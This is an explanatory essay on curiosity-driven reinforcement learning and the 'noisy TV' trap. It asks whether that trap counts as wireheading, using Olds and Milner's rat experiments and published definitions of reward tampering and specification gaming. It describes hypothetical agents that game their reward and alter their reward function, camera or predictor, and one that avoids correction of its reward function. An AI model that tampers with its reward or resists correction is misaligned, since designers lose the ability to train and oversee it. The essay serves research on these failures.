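# Curiosity traps and wireheading: how far the comparison with reward tampering holds

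## Curiosity rewards, the noisy TV and the question of wireheading

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. Some designers give agents extra reward for encountering things they fail to predict, and call such agents curious. This helps them explore, but a curious agent that comes upon pure randomness, such as a television showing static, may stay in front of it and stop exploring. The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats stimulated the reward centres of their own brains. It describes an agent that gets reward by acting on the process that produces it instead of doing what the designer meant the reward to encourage. The rat and the curious agent both collect reward without achieving anything, but whether they fail in the same way depends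 on what counts as acting on a reward process, which authors define differently.

### Agents, rewards and curiosity

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as one frame of a video game, and selects an action, such as a step to the left. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. Early in training, the policy is close to random. The learning algorithm then adjusts it so that the agent more often takes actions that tend to bring more reward.

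A policy that takes a small reward now and forfeits a large one later is usually a bad policy, so the algorithm works on a sum over time. It adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the sum.

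This sum does not include the designer's purpose. If a behaviour the designer never thought of yields more reward, training pushes the policy towards it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives.

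Trial and error works poorly when rewards are rare. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used a navigation task from the video game Doom with nine rooms connected by corridors and a vest in one spot. The agent can move forward, left or right, or do nothing. It receives a reward of 1 for finding the vest and zero for everything else, and each attempt lasts at most 2,100 steps. The shortest route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. An agent that moves at random will rarely find the vest, and until it does, every reward is zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

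The usual remedy is to add an intrinsic reward. Task rewards such as the vest are extrinsic, while intrinsic rewards are "generated by the agent itself" (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*) from its own learning or experience. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) writes the total reward at each step as rᵉ + βrⁱ, where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward and β is a weight set by the designer. The learning algorithm receives only the total and treats both parts alike.

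Some intrinsic rewards are based on novelty, for instance on how often the agent has visited a place. Others are based on the agent's ignorance, and the simplest of these is prediction error. The agent has a predictor, a learned model that forecasts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The agent's program computes the intrinsic reward as the difference between the forecast and the actual observation, typically squared. The predictor trains on the same experience, so the reward is high in new places and shrinks as the forecasts improve. The agent therefore tends to move towards what it has not yet learned to predict.

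Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone, with no task reward, in 54 simulated environments. In 75 per cent of the Atari games, the better of their two main variants scored more points than an agent acting at random, though in a few games the curious agent did worse. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, they explain that the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict as more bricks disappear, whereas losing the last life brings back the opening screen, which the predictor has already learned. An agent trained only on prediction error is therefore rewarded for continuing to play well. Burda and colleagues suspect that game design also helps, since designers build games that lead a player from one new thing to the next.

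### Schmidhuber's proposal and the noisy TV

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose paper *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". The paper also described an earlier scheme, from his 1990 thesis and a companion paper of 1991, that rewarded the agent whenever the predictor's expectation differed from reality. Since the predictor keeps learning, any given disagreement should eventually disappear. The agent then becomes "bored", in his term, and moves on to parts of the environment that it cannot yet predict.

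Schmidhuber saw at once that an agent rewarded for prediction error would keep collecting reward from the inherently unpredictable parts of its environment, where its predictor keeps failing and cannot improve. He proposed rewarding improvement instead, measured by the change in the reliability of the predictor's forecasts. He tested this in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The predictor's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. He compared the method only with random search, so the experiment does not measure how an agent rewarded for raw error would have performed. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compare the two schemes in *Curiosity-Critic* and find that the trap comes from rewarding raw error. The reward for improvement fades on random events as training proceeds, though its estimate of what is unlearnable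 is noisy.

The name "noisy TV" now covers any source of observations that stay unpredictable however long an agent watches. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trace it to the picture of an agent dwelling on an unpredictable screen. Every frame of static is new, and watching doesn't help to predict any pixel of the next one, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can sit there collecting reward indefinitely. Schmidhuber's 1991 paper doesn't mention a television, but his later essay *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent in front of a screen full of white noise, and Pathak and colleagues credit the television to a 2010 paper of his. Pathak and colleagues make the same point with leaves moving in a breeze, and use the term "artificial curiosity trap".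 Burda and colleagues put a television into a simulated maze and let the agent control it. Hou and colleagues still call robust exploration near such sources an open problem, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) brings the noisy TV into a discussion of agents built on language models.

### Rats at the lever

Wireheading, the other half of the comparison, began with an accident. James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, was using a hand-held button to give a rat brief electric shocks through an electrode in its brain as it moved about an open field. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last shock. He and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats operate the current themselves.

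Olds and Milner (1954) published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, and NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, an account from neuroscientists at Stanford, describes the procedure. Each rat sat in a box with a large lever. For three hours, every press sent current into the electrode, and for a further half hour the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner compared the share of 30-second intervals in each period in which the rat pressed at least once. With the electrode in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, rats pressed persistently for the current alone. Olds and Milner called this reward's control over behaviour "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" in animal experiments up to then. At some other sites the rats avoided the lever, and at many the current made no difference.

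The famous picture of a rat that presses until it collapses comes from later work. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported rates as high as 7,000 presses an hour at one site. When he ran rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus for 24 or 48 hours, they kept pressing for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. In another test, which Olds described in a first-person account, a rat that had gone 24 hours without eating could walk to food at the end of either arm of a T-shaped maze. It received the current halfway down the right arm and stopped there, never going on to the food. Olds also found that the effect depended on the site. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the whole day,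 so something like satiation did set in. Later retellings omit this detail. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writes of rats that preferred stimulation to food "to the point of starvation", and Everitt and colleagues write of rats that forgot to eat and sleep.

The word "wireheading" comes from the science-fiction writer Larry Niven, who wrote in 1969 about "wireheads", people who run current into the pleasure centres of their brains through an implant. Writers on artificial intelligence adopted it for agents that tamper with their own reward. A rat's brain normally signals reward when the animal eats or mates, which steers it towards things that help it survive and breed. In Olds and Milner's experiment, the current set off this signal without the food, so the term fits. But the researchers put the wire in, and the rat only pressed a lever it found in its box. Everitt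 and colleagues nonetheless list the experiment as a real case of tampering with a reward function.

### The argument for the comparison, and three against it

The argument for calling the agent at the television a wirehead starts from the source of its reward. A reward for reaching a vest depends on a fact about the world, whereas prediction error also depends on what the agent's own predictor forecast. Static is rewarding because the predictor fails on it, and a correct forecast would end the reward. The agent is thus rewarded for its own shortcoming, much as the rat is rewarded by a current in its own brain, and neither reward marks anything worth having. Burda and colleagues come close to this argument when they observe that an agent which is itself the source of the randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress". Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, draws the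 parallel more directly. He gave agents simulated needs, rewarded them for relieving those needs, and added an action that resets the needs instantly. He likens this tampering action to the noisy TV because the agent controls both and both give intrinsic reward while doing nothing for the task. He does not call the television wireheading, a word he keeps for tampering with the reward channel.

That restriction leads to the objection that the agent watching the television does not tamper with anything. It changes neither the program that computes its reward nor its camera. The static is real, the agent's forecast is wrong, and the reward function measures the error correctly. Everitt and colleagues limit reward tampering to improper influence on the reward process and exclude gaming, in which an agent gets reward for unwanted behaviour from an intact but badly chosen reward function. By that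 definition, the noisy TV looks like gaming. The objection is weaker if the predictor counts as part of the reward process, because an agent that chooses what to look at also chooses what its predictor trains on, and so has some influence over its later rewards.

Another objection is that the mistake lies with the designer, who wrote a formula that rewards prediction error. The agent did what it was rewarded for by finding the place where prediction error is highest. The reply to this objection distinguishes intended from observed reward. Schmidhuber defined curiosity as a desire to *improve* a predictor, and an agent that watches static improves nothing. So the objection depends on whether "what the reward was meant to encourage" refers to the formula or to the purpose for which somebody chose it. If it refers to the formula, hardly anything would count as wireheading, since an agent that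 seizes its own reward signal also increases the number its designer told it to increase.

The remaining objection is that the harm is bounded. An agent stuck at a television wastes training time and learns little, and its designer can notice this and move the television or change the reward. The wireheading cases that worry people involve behaviour that a stuck explorer doesn't show. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives updates from its manufacturer over a wireless link, designs its own update and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum. They also imagine one that alters its reward function and avoids having it corrected. But this objection assumes that the term "wireheading" should apply only to dangerous behaviour. Someone who defines wireheading by how an agent obtains its reward can grant that the television is harmless and still call the agent a wirehead.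 Bounded harm also doesn't imply bounded reward. As Metoyer points out, the reward from prediction error has no upper limit, and an agent with an unlimited source of reward may have more reason to hold on to it as its abilities grow.

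## How unpredictable noise holds a prediction-error agent

The reward from prediction error has no upper limit because some errors remain however well the predictor learns. The remaining error can be calculated from the reward formula, and this explains why an agent comes to prefer unpredictable noise to places it could still learn about.

### The reward and its floor

At each step, the agents of Burda and colleagues receive the reward

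rₜ = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and xₜ₊₁ is the next observation. The function φ usually condenses an observation, such as an image, into a shorter list of numbers, its features. The probability p is what the predictor assigned to the next observation's features before they appeared. Information theorists call −log p the surprisal. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. With base-2 logarithms, an outcome with probability 1/2 gives a reward of 1, and an outcome with probability 1/8 gives a reward of 3.

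In practice the predictor of Burda and colleagues outputs a single forecast f and no probabilities. To get from one to the other, they assume that outcomes scatter around the forecast in a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a fixed variance σ². An outcome y that consists of d numbers then has the probability density

p(y) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) × exp(−‖y − f‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖y − f‖² is the sum of the squared differences between outcome and forecast. Taking the negative logarithm gives

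−log p(y) = ‖y − f‖² / 2σ² + (d/2) log(2πσ²)

Because the variance is fixed, the second term is the same at every step and the division by 2σ² scales all rewards equally, so neither affects which outcomes get more reward. Dropping both leaves the squared error ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖², which Burda and colleagues use as the reward.

Now suppose that the predictor becomes perfect, in the sense that its probabilities equal the true ones. An outcome that was certain pays nothing. An outcome that was uncertain still pays, because even a perfect predictor gave it a probability below 1. The average payment is

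H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

where P(y) is the true probability of outcome y and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. This quantity is the entropy of the transition from one observation to the next. For a fair coin it is 1 bit, on the first toss and on the millionth.

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the average reward of an imperfect predictor into two parts:

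average surprisal = H(P) + D(P‖p)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖p), measures how far the predictor's probabilities p are from the true probabilities P, and it is zero only when they agree. A predictor that expects heads 90 per cent of the time from a fair coin gives its agent an average reward of about 1.74 bits per toss. Training removes the 0.74 bits that come from the predictor's mistake about the coin, but the other 1 bit remains.

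Achiam and Sastry wanted to reward the agent with D(P‖p) alone, which shrinks as the predictor learns, but computing it requires the true probabilities, which the agent does not know. So in one version of their method they reward the sum of D(P‖p) and the entropy, assuming that the entropy is small and the predictor is still far from the true probabilities. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the same shortcut as treating the environment as deterministic, and notes that exploration by prediction error fails when this is false.

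The best single forecast of a random outcome is its average, and even that forecast has a squared error equal, on average, to the outcome's variance. Bhaskara and Wang built a simulated world in which some places show a screen of 200 pixels, each of them 0 or 1 at random. The best forecast is 0.5 for every pixel. It misses each one by 0.5, so the squared error is 200 × 0.25 = 50 on every frame, no matter how many frames the agent has seen.

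Noise can have low entropy and still have high variance. If a single coin toss turned all 200 pixels black or white together, the entropy would be 1 bit instead of 200, but the best forecast would still be 0.5 for every pixel and the squared error would still be 50. An agent rewarded for squared error therefore gets as much reward from a lamp that flickers at random as from a screen full of static.

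The floor exists because prediction error is an imperfect measure of ignorance. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, illustrate this with a bet on a hidden die roll. Someone who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but if they know the game, the loss is obvious once the die is revealed. Further bets would teach them nothing about the game, yet an agent rewarded for surprisal would keep betting.

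### A corridor and a television

Suppose an agent whose reward is its prediction error can either walk down a corridor or watch a television. The error in the corridor is 1 on the first visit and halves with each later visit as the predictor learns, so the total reward from the corridor can never exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The television gives a reward of 0.3 per step even with the best possible predictor.

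| Visit or step | Corridor pays | Corridor's total | Television pays | Television's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 1.938 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1.969 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 1.984 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

From the third visit on, the television gives more reward per visit than the corridor. After seven steps, its total reward exceeds what the corridor would give if the agent walked it forever. The television is still better with a discount factor of 0.99, where watching it forever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 30 and walking the corridor forever is worth about 1.98.

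Faster learning makes the problem worse. If the corridor's prediction error fell to a quarter of its previous value with each visit, the television would give more reward than the corridor from the second visit on. The television's error would stay at 0.3, because no amount of learning reduces it.

An agent with a steady supply of new corridors would earn more reward by exploring them than by watching the television. Visiting each new corridor twice yields a total reward of 1.5. If the agent first has to walk k steps through places it already predicts perfectly, it earns 1.5 / (k + 2) per step, which exceeds the television's 0.3 only when k is less than 3. The television therefore does little harm while something new is close by, but it holds the agent once the next new corridor is more than three steps away. This failure matters because designers add curiosity for tasks in which the agent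 must cross long stretches of familiar ground.

The noise also has to be in some places and not others. If every choice led to the same amount of static, the static would add the same reward to each and give the agent no reason to prefer one over another.

Achiam and Sastry saw the problem with their reward but argued that it might not matter, because intrinsic reward is mostly useful long before the predictor has learned everything. If the agent finds the task reward while there is still something to learn, it can pursue that reward once only entropy is left in the intrinsic reward. Their experiments test this only weakly. The simulated robots moved in a deterministic world, and the randomness in the Atari games came from how many frames each action lasted rather than from one spot that an agent could seek out.

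Bhaskara and Wang left out the task reward and confined the noise to one half of a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the noisy half shows a new random pattern at every visit, while each cell in the other half shows a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, which the predictor can learn. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and takes 35,000 steps. An agent rewarded for prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand steps.

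At the end, Bhaskara and Wang measured the predictor's error on the learnable half as the square root of the summed squared error. It averaged 7.11 over five runs, against 2.35 for an agent that had moved at random. A predictor that output 0.5 for every pixel would score 7.07, so the curious agent's predictor ended up practically useless on the half of the world it could have learned. The layout is harsh, with noise in half the cells and at the starting point. Still, the agent got stuck while almost everything learnable was unlearned, which is when Achiam and Sastry expected the reward to work well.

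### Rustling leaves and the remote control

Pathak and colleagues tried to escape the trap by changing what the agent predicts. Their example of a curiosity trap is leaves moving in a breeze, which are too hard to predict pixel by pixel, even though the agent cannot move them and they cannot affect it. The researchers wanted the reward to cover only things the agent controls or that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

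The method uses two neural networks. The first turns each observation into features, a list of 288 numbers, and uses the features of two successive observations to infer which action the agent took in between. Training adjusts the features to make this inference more accurate. The position of a leaf does not help infer whether the agent stepped left or right, so training does not push the features to record it. The second network predicts the next features from the current features and the action. Its squared error is the intrinsic reward, and leaves that do not appear in the features cannot add to that error.

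The method can leave out too much. Neither the leaves nor the other driver's car helps identify the agent's last action, so the features may omit both, although Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep the car. Burda and colleagues list as a possible drawback that the features may miss important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

To test the method, Pathak and colleagues filled 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise in the Doom task, starting the agent 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route. The agent with the learned features achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels struggled, although it had managed the same task without the noise. The noise covered the same part of the view wherever the agent went, so it could not draw the agent to any particular place. It probably hurt the pixel-predicting agent by masking the smaller errors that mark a new room.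 The experiment shows that the learned features filter out noise the agent cannot influence, but it did not include a source of noise that the agent could approach or switch on.

Suppose the agent has a remote control that switches a television to a random channel. A change of picture then shows that the agent pressed the button, so features that help infer the agent's actions must record something about which channel is on. But the next channel is random, so the second network cannot forecast those features, and every press produces an error and a reward. The method keeps whatever depends on the agent's actions, which here includes the noise. This is a weakness whether or not pressing the button counts as tampering, which depends on how one defines the term.

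Hou and colleagues measured the effect in a simple task with a car in a valley, whose state is its position and speed. They added an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers whenever the agent used it. They divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. An agent using Pathak and colleagues' features visited 90.9 per cent of the bins without the extra control and 12.8 per cent with it. Any agent would probably lose some coverage, since the car cannot move while frozen, but the six other methods tested with the same control all lost less.

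### The television in the maze

The best-known test of the remote control came earlier, in 2018, when Burda and colleagues tried the thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and zero otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time.

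Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. They tested one agent that used the features of Pathak and colleagues and another that used the output of a neural network with random, fixed settings. They expected the television to be an "irresistible attraction". The television drastically slowed learning for both agents, but when the experiment ran for long enough, the agent still reached the goal consistently by the end of some runs.

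The corridor example suggests why the trap did not always hold. The television gives a steady reward, but the reward at the goal is still available. An agent in training still takes some random actions, which may occasionally carry it away from the television and through the maze. Once it has found the goal a few times, the learning algorithm can compare the two rewards. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, which had no goal, the agent stayed with the noise. This fits Achiam and Sastry's argument that a task reward can free the agent from the trap if the agent finds it, although the television made finding it much slower in the maze.

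Burda and colleagues built the maze because they had seen no such trap in the ordinary games they tested, though something close to one appeared by accident. When two curious players competed at Pong, they earned rewards by keeping the ball in play, and their rallies grew so long that the game program broke down. It began to cycle through random background colours and ignored the players' actions. But this was a software fault, and the players could not have returned to it at will.

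Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, describe a trap that is part of the Atari game Bank Heist. They noticed it in published videos of an agent that used the features of Pathak and colleagues. In the game, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and avoids the police. Whenever the car leaves a maze at the side of the screen, the banks move to new, random positions. The car can also drop dynamite, and the agent cannot predict when it will explode. Trained on intrinsic reward alone, the agent first explored the maze, then settled into repeatedly driving in and out at the side while dropping dynamite.

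An earlier version of the paper by Mavor-Parker and colleagues reports that the trapped agent in Bank Heist scored well. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, which counted as robberies, so the score rose while the share of the maze that the car covered fell sharply. This matters for the 2018 results because Burda and colleagues judged their agents mainly by game score, which would have made a trapped agent in Bank Heist look successful. Their failure to see traps in ordinary games is therefore weaker evidence against such traps than it first appears. This doesn't show that such traps are common, and most of the other methods that Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried in Bank Heist seemed largely unaffected by this one.

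### Unpredictable without being random

Static and dice are the clearest examples of a noisy TV, but an agent can get stuck even in a world without randomness. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error. The predictor may have seen too few similar examples. The outcome may be random. The predictor may lack necessary information or be too simple for the pattern. Finally, training may fail to find a good predictor even though one exists. Only the first cause makes prediction error a useful guide for exploration, because visiting a place supplies the missing examples. The other three can keep the reward high for as long as the agent stays.

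Missing information is probably the most common of these outside the laboratory. The order of a shuffled pack of cards is fixed, but to an agent that sees only the backs, each new card is as unpredictable as a roll of a die. Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the observation leaves out something that determines what happens next. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the example of a curious warehouse robot that gets distracted by watching another robot whose goal it does not understand. The other robot may follow a strict plan that the camera image does not show. The trap in Bank Heist may also come from missing information, because Atari games are largely deterministic programs and the new positions of the banks presumably depend on something in memory that never appears on the screen.

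A predictor can also have all the information it needs but be too simple to use it. If a screen showed the digits of π in order, they would follow a fixed rule, yet a small neural network would predict them no better than random digits. Faulty training has the same effect. For example, if the learning algorithm adjusts the predictor in steps that are too large, the forecasts may keep overshooting and never settle. In the maze paper, Burda and colleagues warn that a poor learning algorithm, a weak class of models or partial observability can cause the same problem as true randomness.

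Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a standard result from statistics to show why the agent cannot tell these cases apart by its reward. The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of three terms:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the scatter of outcomes that the predictor's input does not determine, so it includes the face-down cards as well as the static. Bias is the gap between the true average outcome and the predictor's average forecast over many possible training sets. It stays large when the predictor is too simple. Variance is how much the forecast varies with the particular data the predictor happened to see, and it shrinks as data accumulate. A curious agent should go where variance is large, since that is the term its own experience will reduce. But it receives only the sum of the three terms, so it cannot tell which one made the sum large.

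A better camera can make the face-down cards predictable, and a larger network can learn a pattern that a smaller one missed, but neither can make a fair coin predictable. Bhaskara and Wang point out that, for a real predictor of limited size, the error that remains after training includes whatever that predictor cannot learn as well as the true randomness. The remaining error therefore depends on the agent as well as on the world. The screen with the digits of π would trap an agent with a small network, but an agent whose predictor could calculate the digits would soon get no more reward from the screen than from the corridor.

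## What counts as reward tampering, tested on six sources of noise

An agent rewarded for prediction error can seek out unpredictable things, create them, or interfere with the camera and the predictor that determine its reward. Researchers disagree about where in this range a bad choice of what to look at becomes tampering. Six cases help show where they disagree, ordered so that the agent plays a larger part in producing the error each time.

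1. The agent comes upon leaves rustling in the wind and stays to watch them.
2. It comes upon a television that is already showing static.
3. It has a remote control, and each press switches a television to a random channel.
4. It builds a noise machine, such as a lamp that flickers at random.
5. It feeds static into its own camera, for instance by working a cable loose.
6. It overwrites its predictor with a program that always forecasts wrongly.

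In all six cases the agent can go on collecting reward without learning anything more, although its designer wanted it to explore.

### Broken conditions and false inputs

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues consider the whole process that produces the reward, including the sensors that supply information about the world and the reward function, a program that turns this information into a number. The process may also include a way for the user to update the program. The user relies on certain conditions to ensure that the program matches the intended reward, either immediately or after some updates. Typically, these conditions require that the agent not interfere with the program's code or the feedback that trains it. An agent commits reward-function tampering when it influences the program by breaking one of these conditions.

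Their example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended reward is a = 1 for each diamond and b = −1 for each rock. The program starts out rewarding rocks instead, but visiting the user's square corrects it. Two other squares switch a and b between 1 and −1 when the agent stands on them. The conditions are that the agent neither avoids the user nor steps on those two squares. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will break these conditions, set both values to 1 and collect every diamond and rock. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

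In reward-input tampering, the agent leaves the reward program intact but gives it misleading input. A reward function works from an observation, such as a camera image, and the designer assumes a certain relationship between that observation and the features of the world that matter to the task. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, such as the change in the image when the agent turns its head. The agent tampers when it changes the relationship beyond the range the designer intended. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to small pictures taped over part of the lens. The fake diamonds move with the agent, so it can fill its view with them, walk to the goal area and receive reward for diamonds that are not there.

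Everitt and colleagues draw both kinds of tampering in causal influence diagrams, where squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards, circles for everything else and arrows for causal influence. In the intended case, arrows lead from a decision to the state of the world and from there to the reward. To show reward-function tampering, they add a circle for the settings of the reward function, such as a and b, on a path from the decision to the reward. To show reward-input tampering, they add a circle for the relationship between world and observation, on a path from the decision to the observation and then to the reward. An agent can use a variable as a means to reward only if the variable lies on a path from its decision to the reward, and even then tampering with it may not increase the reward.

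Gaming is harder to classify because Everitt and colleagues exclude it from reward tampering but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which the agent gives the reward function misleading inputs. Input tampering differs from other gaming because it changes the relationship between the world and the function's inputs. If a reward function assigns too much reward to certain places, an agent can go there and get that reward without changing this relationship.

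They also acknowledge that an ordinary description of an environment does not settle whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Someone first has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and which conditions the designer was relying on. The formula for prediction error does not specify these, so for the six cases one has to infer the conditions from the purpose of the reward.

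### An agent that cannot reach its own parts

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, compare the agent with an idealised "dualistic" one that stands outside its environment, so they don't need to ask what the designer intended. The dualistic agent can change the state of the world but cannot reach its own sensors, memory or code. A real agent is a physical part of the world and may be able to reach them. Majha and colleagues call it partially embedded and list six routes by which it could raise its reward from the inside, and a curious agent has a version of each.

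| Route | What the agent changes | A curious agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The number itself, after the program has computed it | Writes a huge number over its prediction error |
| Reward function | The rule that computes the number | Replaces the error formula with a fixed maximum |
| Observation signal | The data arriving from the sensors | Substitutes static for the camera's image |
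| Observation function | The process that turns the world into data | Rewires the camera so that every scene comes out as static |
| Belief | The stored estimate of how things stand | Edits the stored forecast before the comparison |
| Belief update | The routine that revises the estimate | Replaces the predictor with a program that always errs |

The last two rows fit loosely, because Majha and colleagues have in mind beliefs about the current state of the world, whereas a forecast is about the next observation.

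The routes that can increase an agent's reward depend on what the program computes the reward from. If the environment delivers the reward directly, faking observations doesn't increase it. If the reward depends on observations, faking them can work, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no dirt closes its eyes. This wouldn't help a robot rewarded for *believing* that the room is clean, because closing its eyes gives it no reason to think the dirt has gone. But it could find the belief in its memory and edit it. Prediction error depends on both an observation and a forecast, so a curious agent could use all six routes to increase its reward.

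The formal definition compares two sets of policies for an environment q, Π_D(q) for the dualistic agent and Π_P(q) for the embedded one. Leaving aside environments they call simple, Majha and colleagues call an agent vulnerable to wireheading if the two sets differ in every environment, and strongly vulnerable if the sets share no policy in any of them. This definition classifies agents rather than single acts. For acts, they add that an embedded agent is wireheading when it acts on anything other than the state of the world. They conjecture that everything else that goes wrong between designer and agent is specification gaming, their term for exploiting flaws in the design of the reward function.

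They admit that their definition may include changes the designer would welcome. A curious agent that wipes a smudge off its own lens changes its observation function, so under their definition it would be wireheading, but Everitt and colleagues would presumably consider a clean lens within the intended range.

### Reward corruption

An earlier paper draws no line between tampering and gaming. In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, grouped every way of receiving the wrong reward under one heading. Their examples include a boat-racing program that circles a lagoon hitting the same targets and loses every race, a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum, and an agent that hijacks its reward channel. They reserve the word "wireheading" for the hijacker, but describe all of these cases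 with one equation:

observed reward in state s = Cₛ(true reward in state s)

The corruption function C can differ from state to state. Where the observed reward is accurate, C leaves the true reward unchanged, but in the shower it turns any true reward into 1. For a curious agent, the true reward would be for learning. If a television gives a reward of 0.3 per step to an agent with nothing left to learn from it, then C(0) = 0.3 in that state. The model assigns each state a fixed true reward, but a room stops being worth a visit once the agent has learned it, so the state has to include what the agent already knows.

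All six sources of noise, from the leaves to the overwritten predictor, are corrupt in this sense. The definition does not distinguish between them, but it shows that they share a problem, which is that the agent cannot identify the corruption from the reward alone. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an ideal agent that knows the environment. They prove that if any pattern of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of every agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. A robot has no more reason to trust the reward it gets for baking cakes than the reward it gets in the shower. Similarly, a curious agent that receives a reward of 0.3 from both a corridor and a television cannot tell from the reward which one it can learn from.

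### Six verdicts

| Source of noise | Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | Majha and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rustling leaves | Gaming | Specification gaming | Corrupt reward |
| Television already on | Gaming | Specification gaming | Corrupt reward |
| Television with remote control | Gaming, but open to dispute | Specification gaming | Corrupt reward |
| Noise machine | Gaming, unless it blocks the agent's view everywhere | Specification gaming | Corrupt reward |
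| Static fed into the camera | Reward-input tampering | Wireheading | Corrupt reward |
| Overwritten predictor | Reward-function tampering | Wireheading | Corrupt reward |

The leaves and the television that is already on are easy cases. Neither involves tampering, because the agent has changed only where it stands and what it looks at, and an explorer has to be free to change both. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed, from ordinary reward hacking, in which the reward function correctly measures what its designer built it to measure but the measurement is a poor guide to the goal. By this test too, watching the leaves is not wireheading, because the agent's prediction error is measured correctly even though it is a poor guide to the goal.

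However, people use the term "wireheading" differently. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short guide to the things people call wireheading, includes specification gaming in its list, though one commenter said they had never heard anyone use the word that way. If specification gaming counts, all six cases are wireheading.

### The remote control

Burda and colleagues introduced their reward as one for "how informative the transition was". They warned that an agent can reward itself if it is the source of the randomness, which makes the agent with the remote control sound like a wirehead.

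Taken literally, though, the warning does not fit the remote control. The predictor receives the agent's action as an input, so pressing buttons at random does not in itself cause prediction error. The error must come from what happens next, when the television switches to a random channel. The agent triggers that event, like someone rolling a die, but the event still happens in the outside world.

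A better argument for calling this tampering comes from Everitt and colleagues, who discuss an agent that puts a picture in front of its camera. They count the picture as input tampering even though the camera still works, because what matters is how the observation relates to the task-relevant features rather than to the world as a whole. If the task concerns diamonds in a goal area, a photograph of diamonds breaks that relationship. A television screen that fills the agent's view hides the rest of the world just as well, so a working camera does not rule out tampering.

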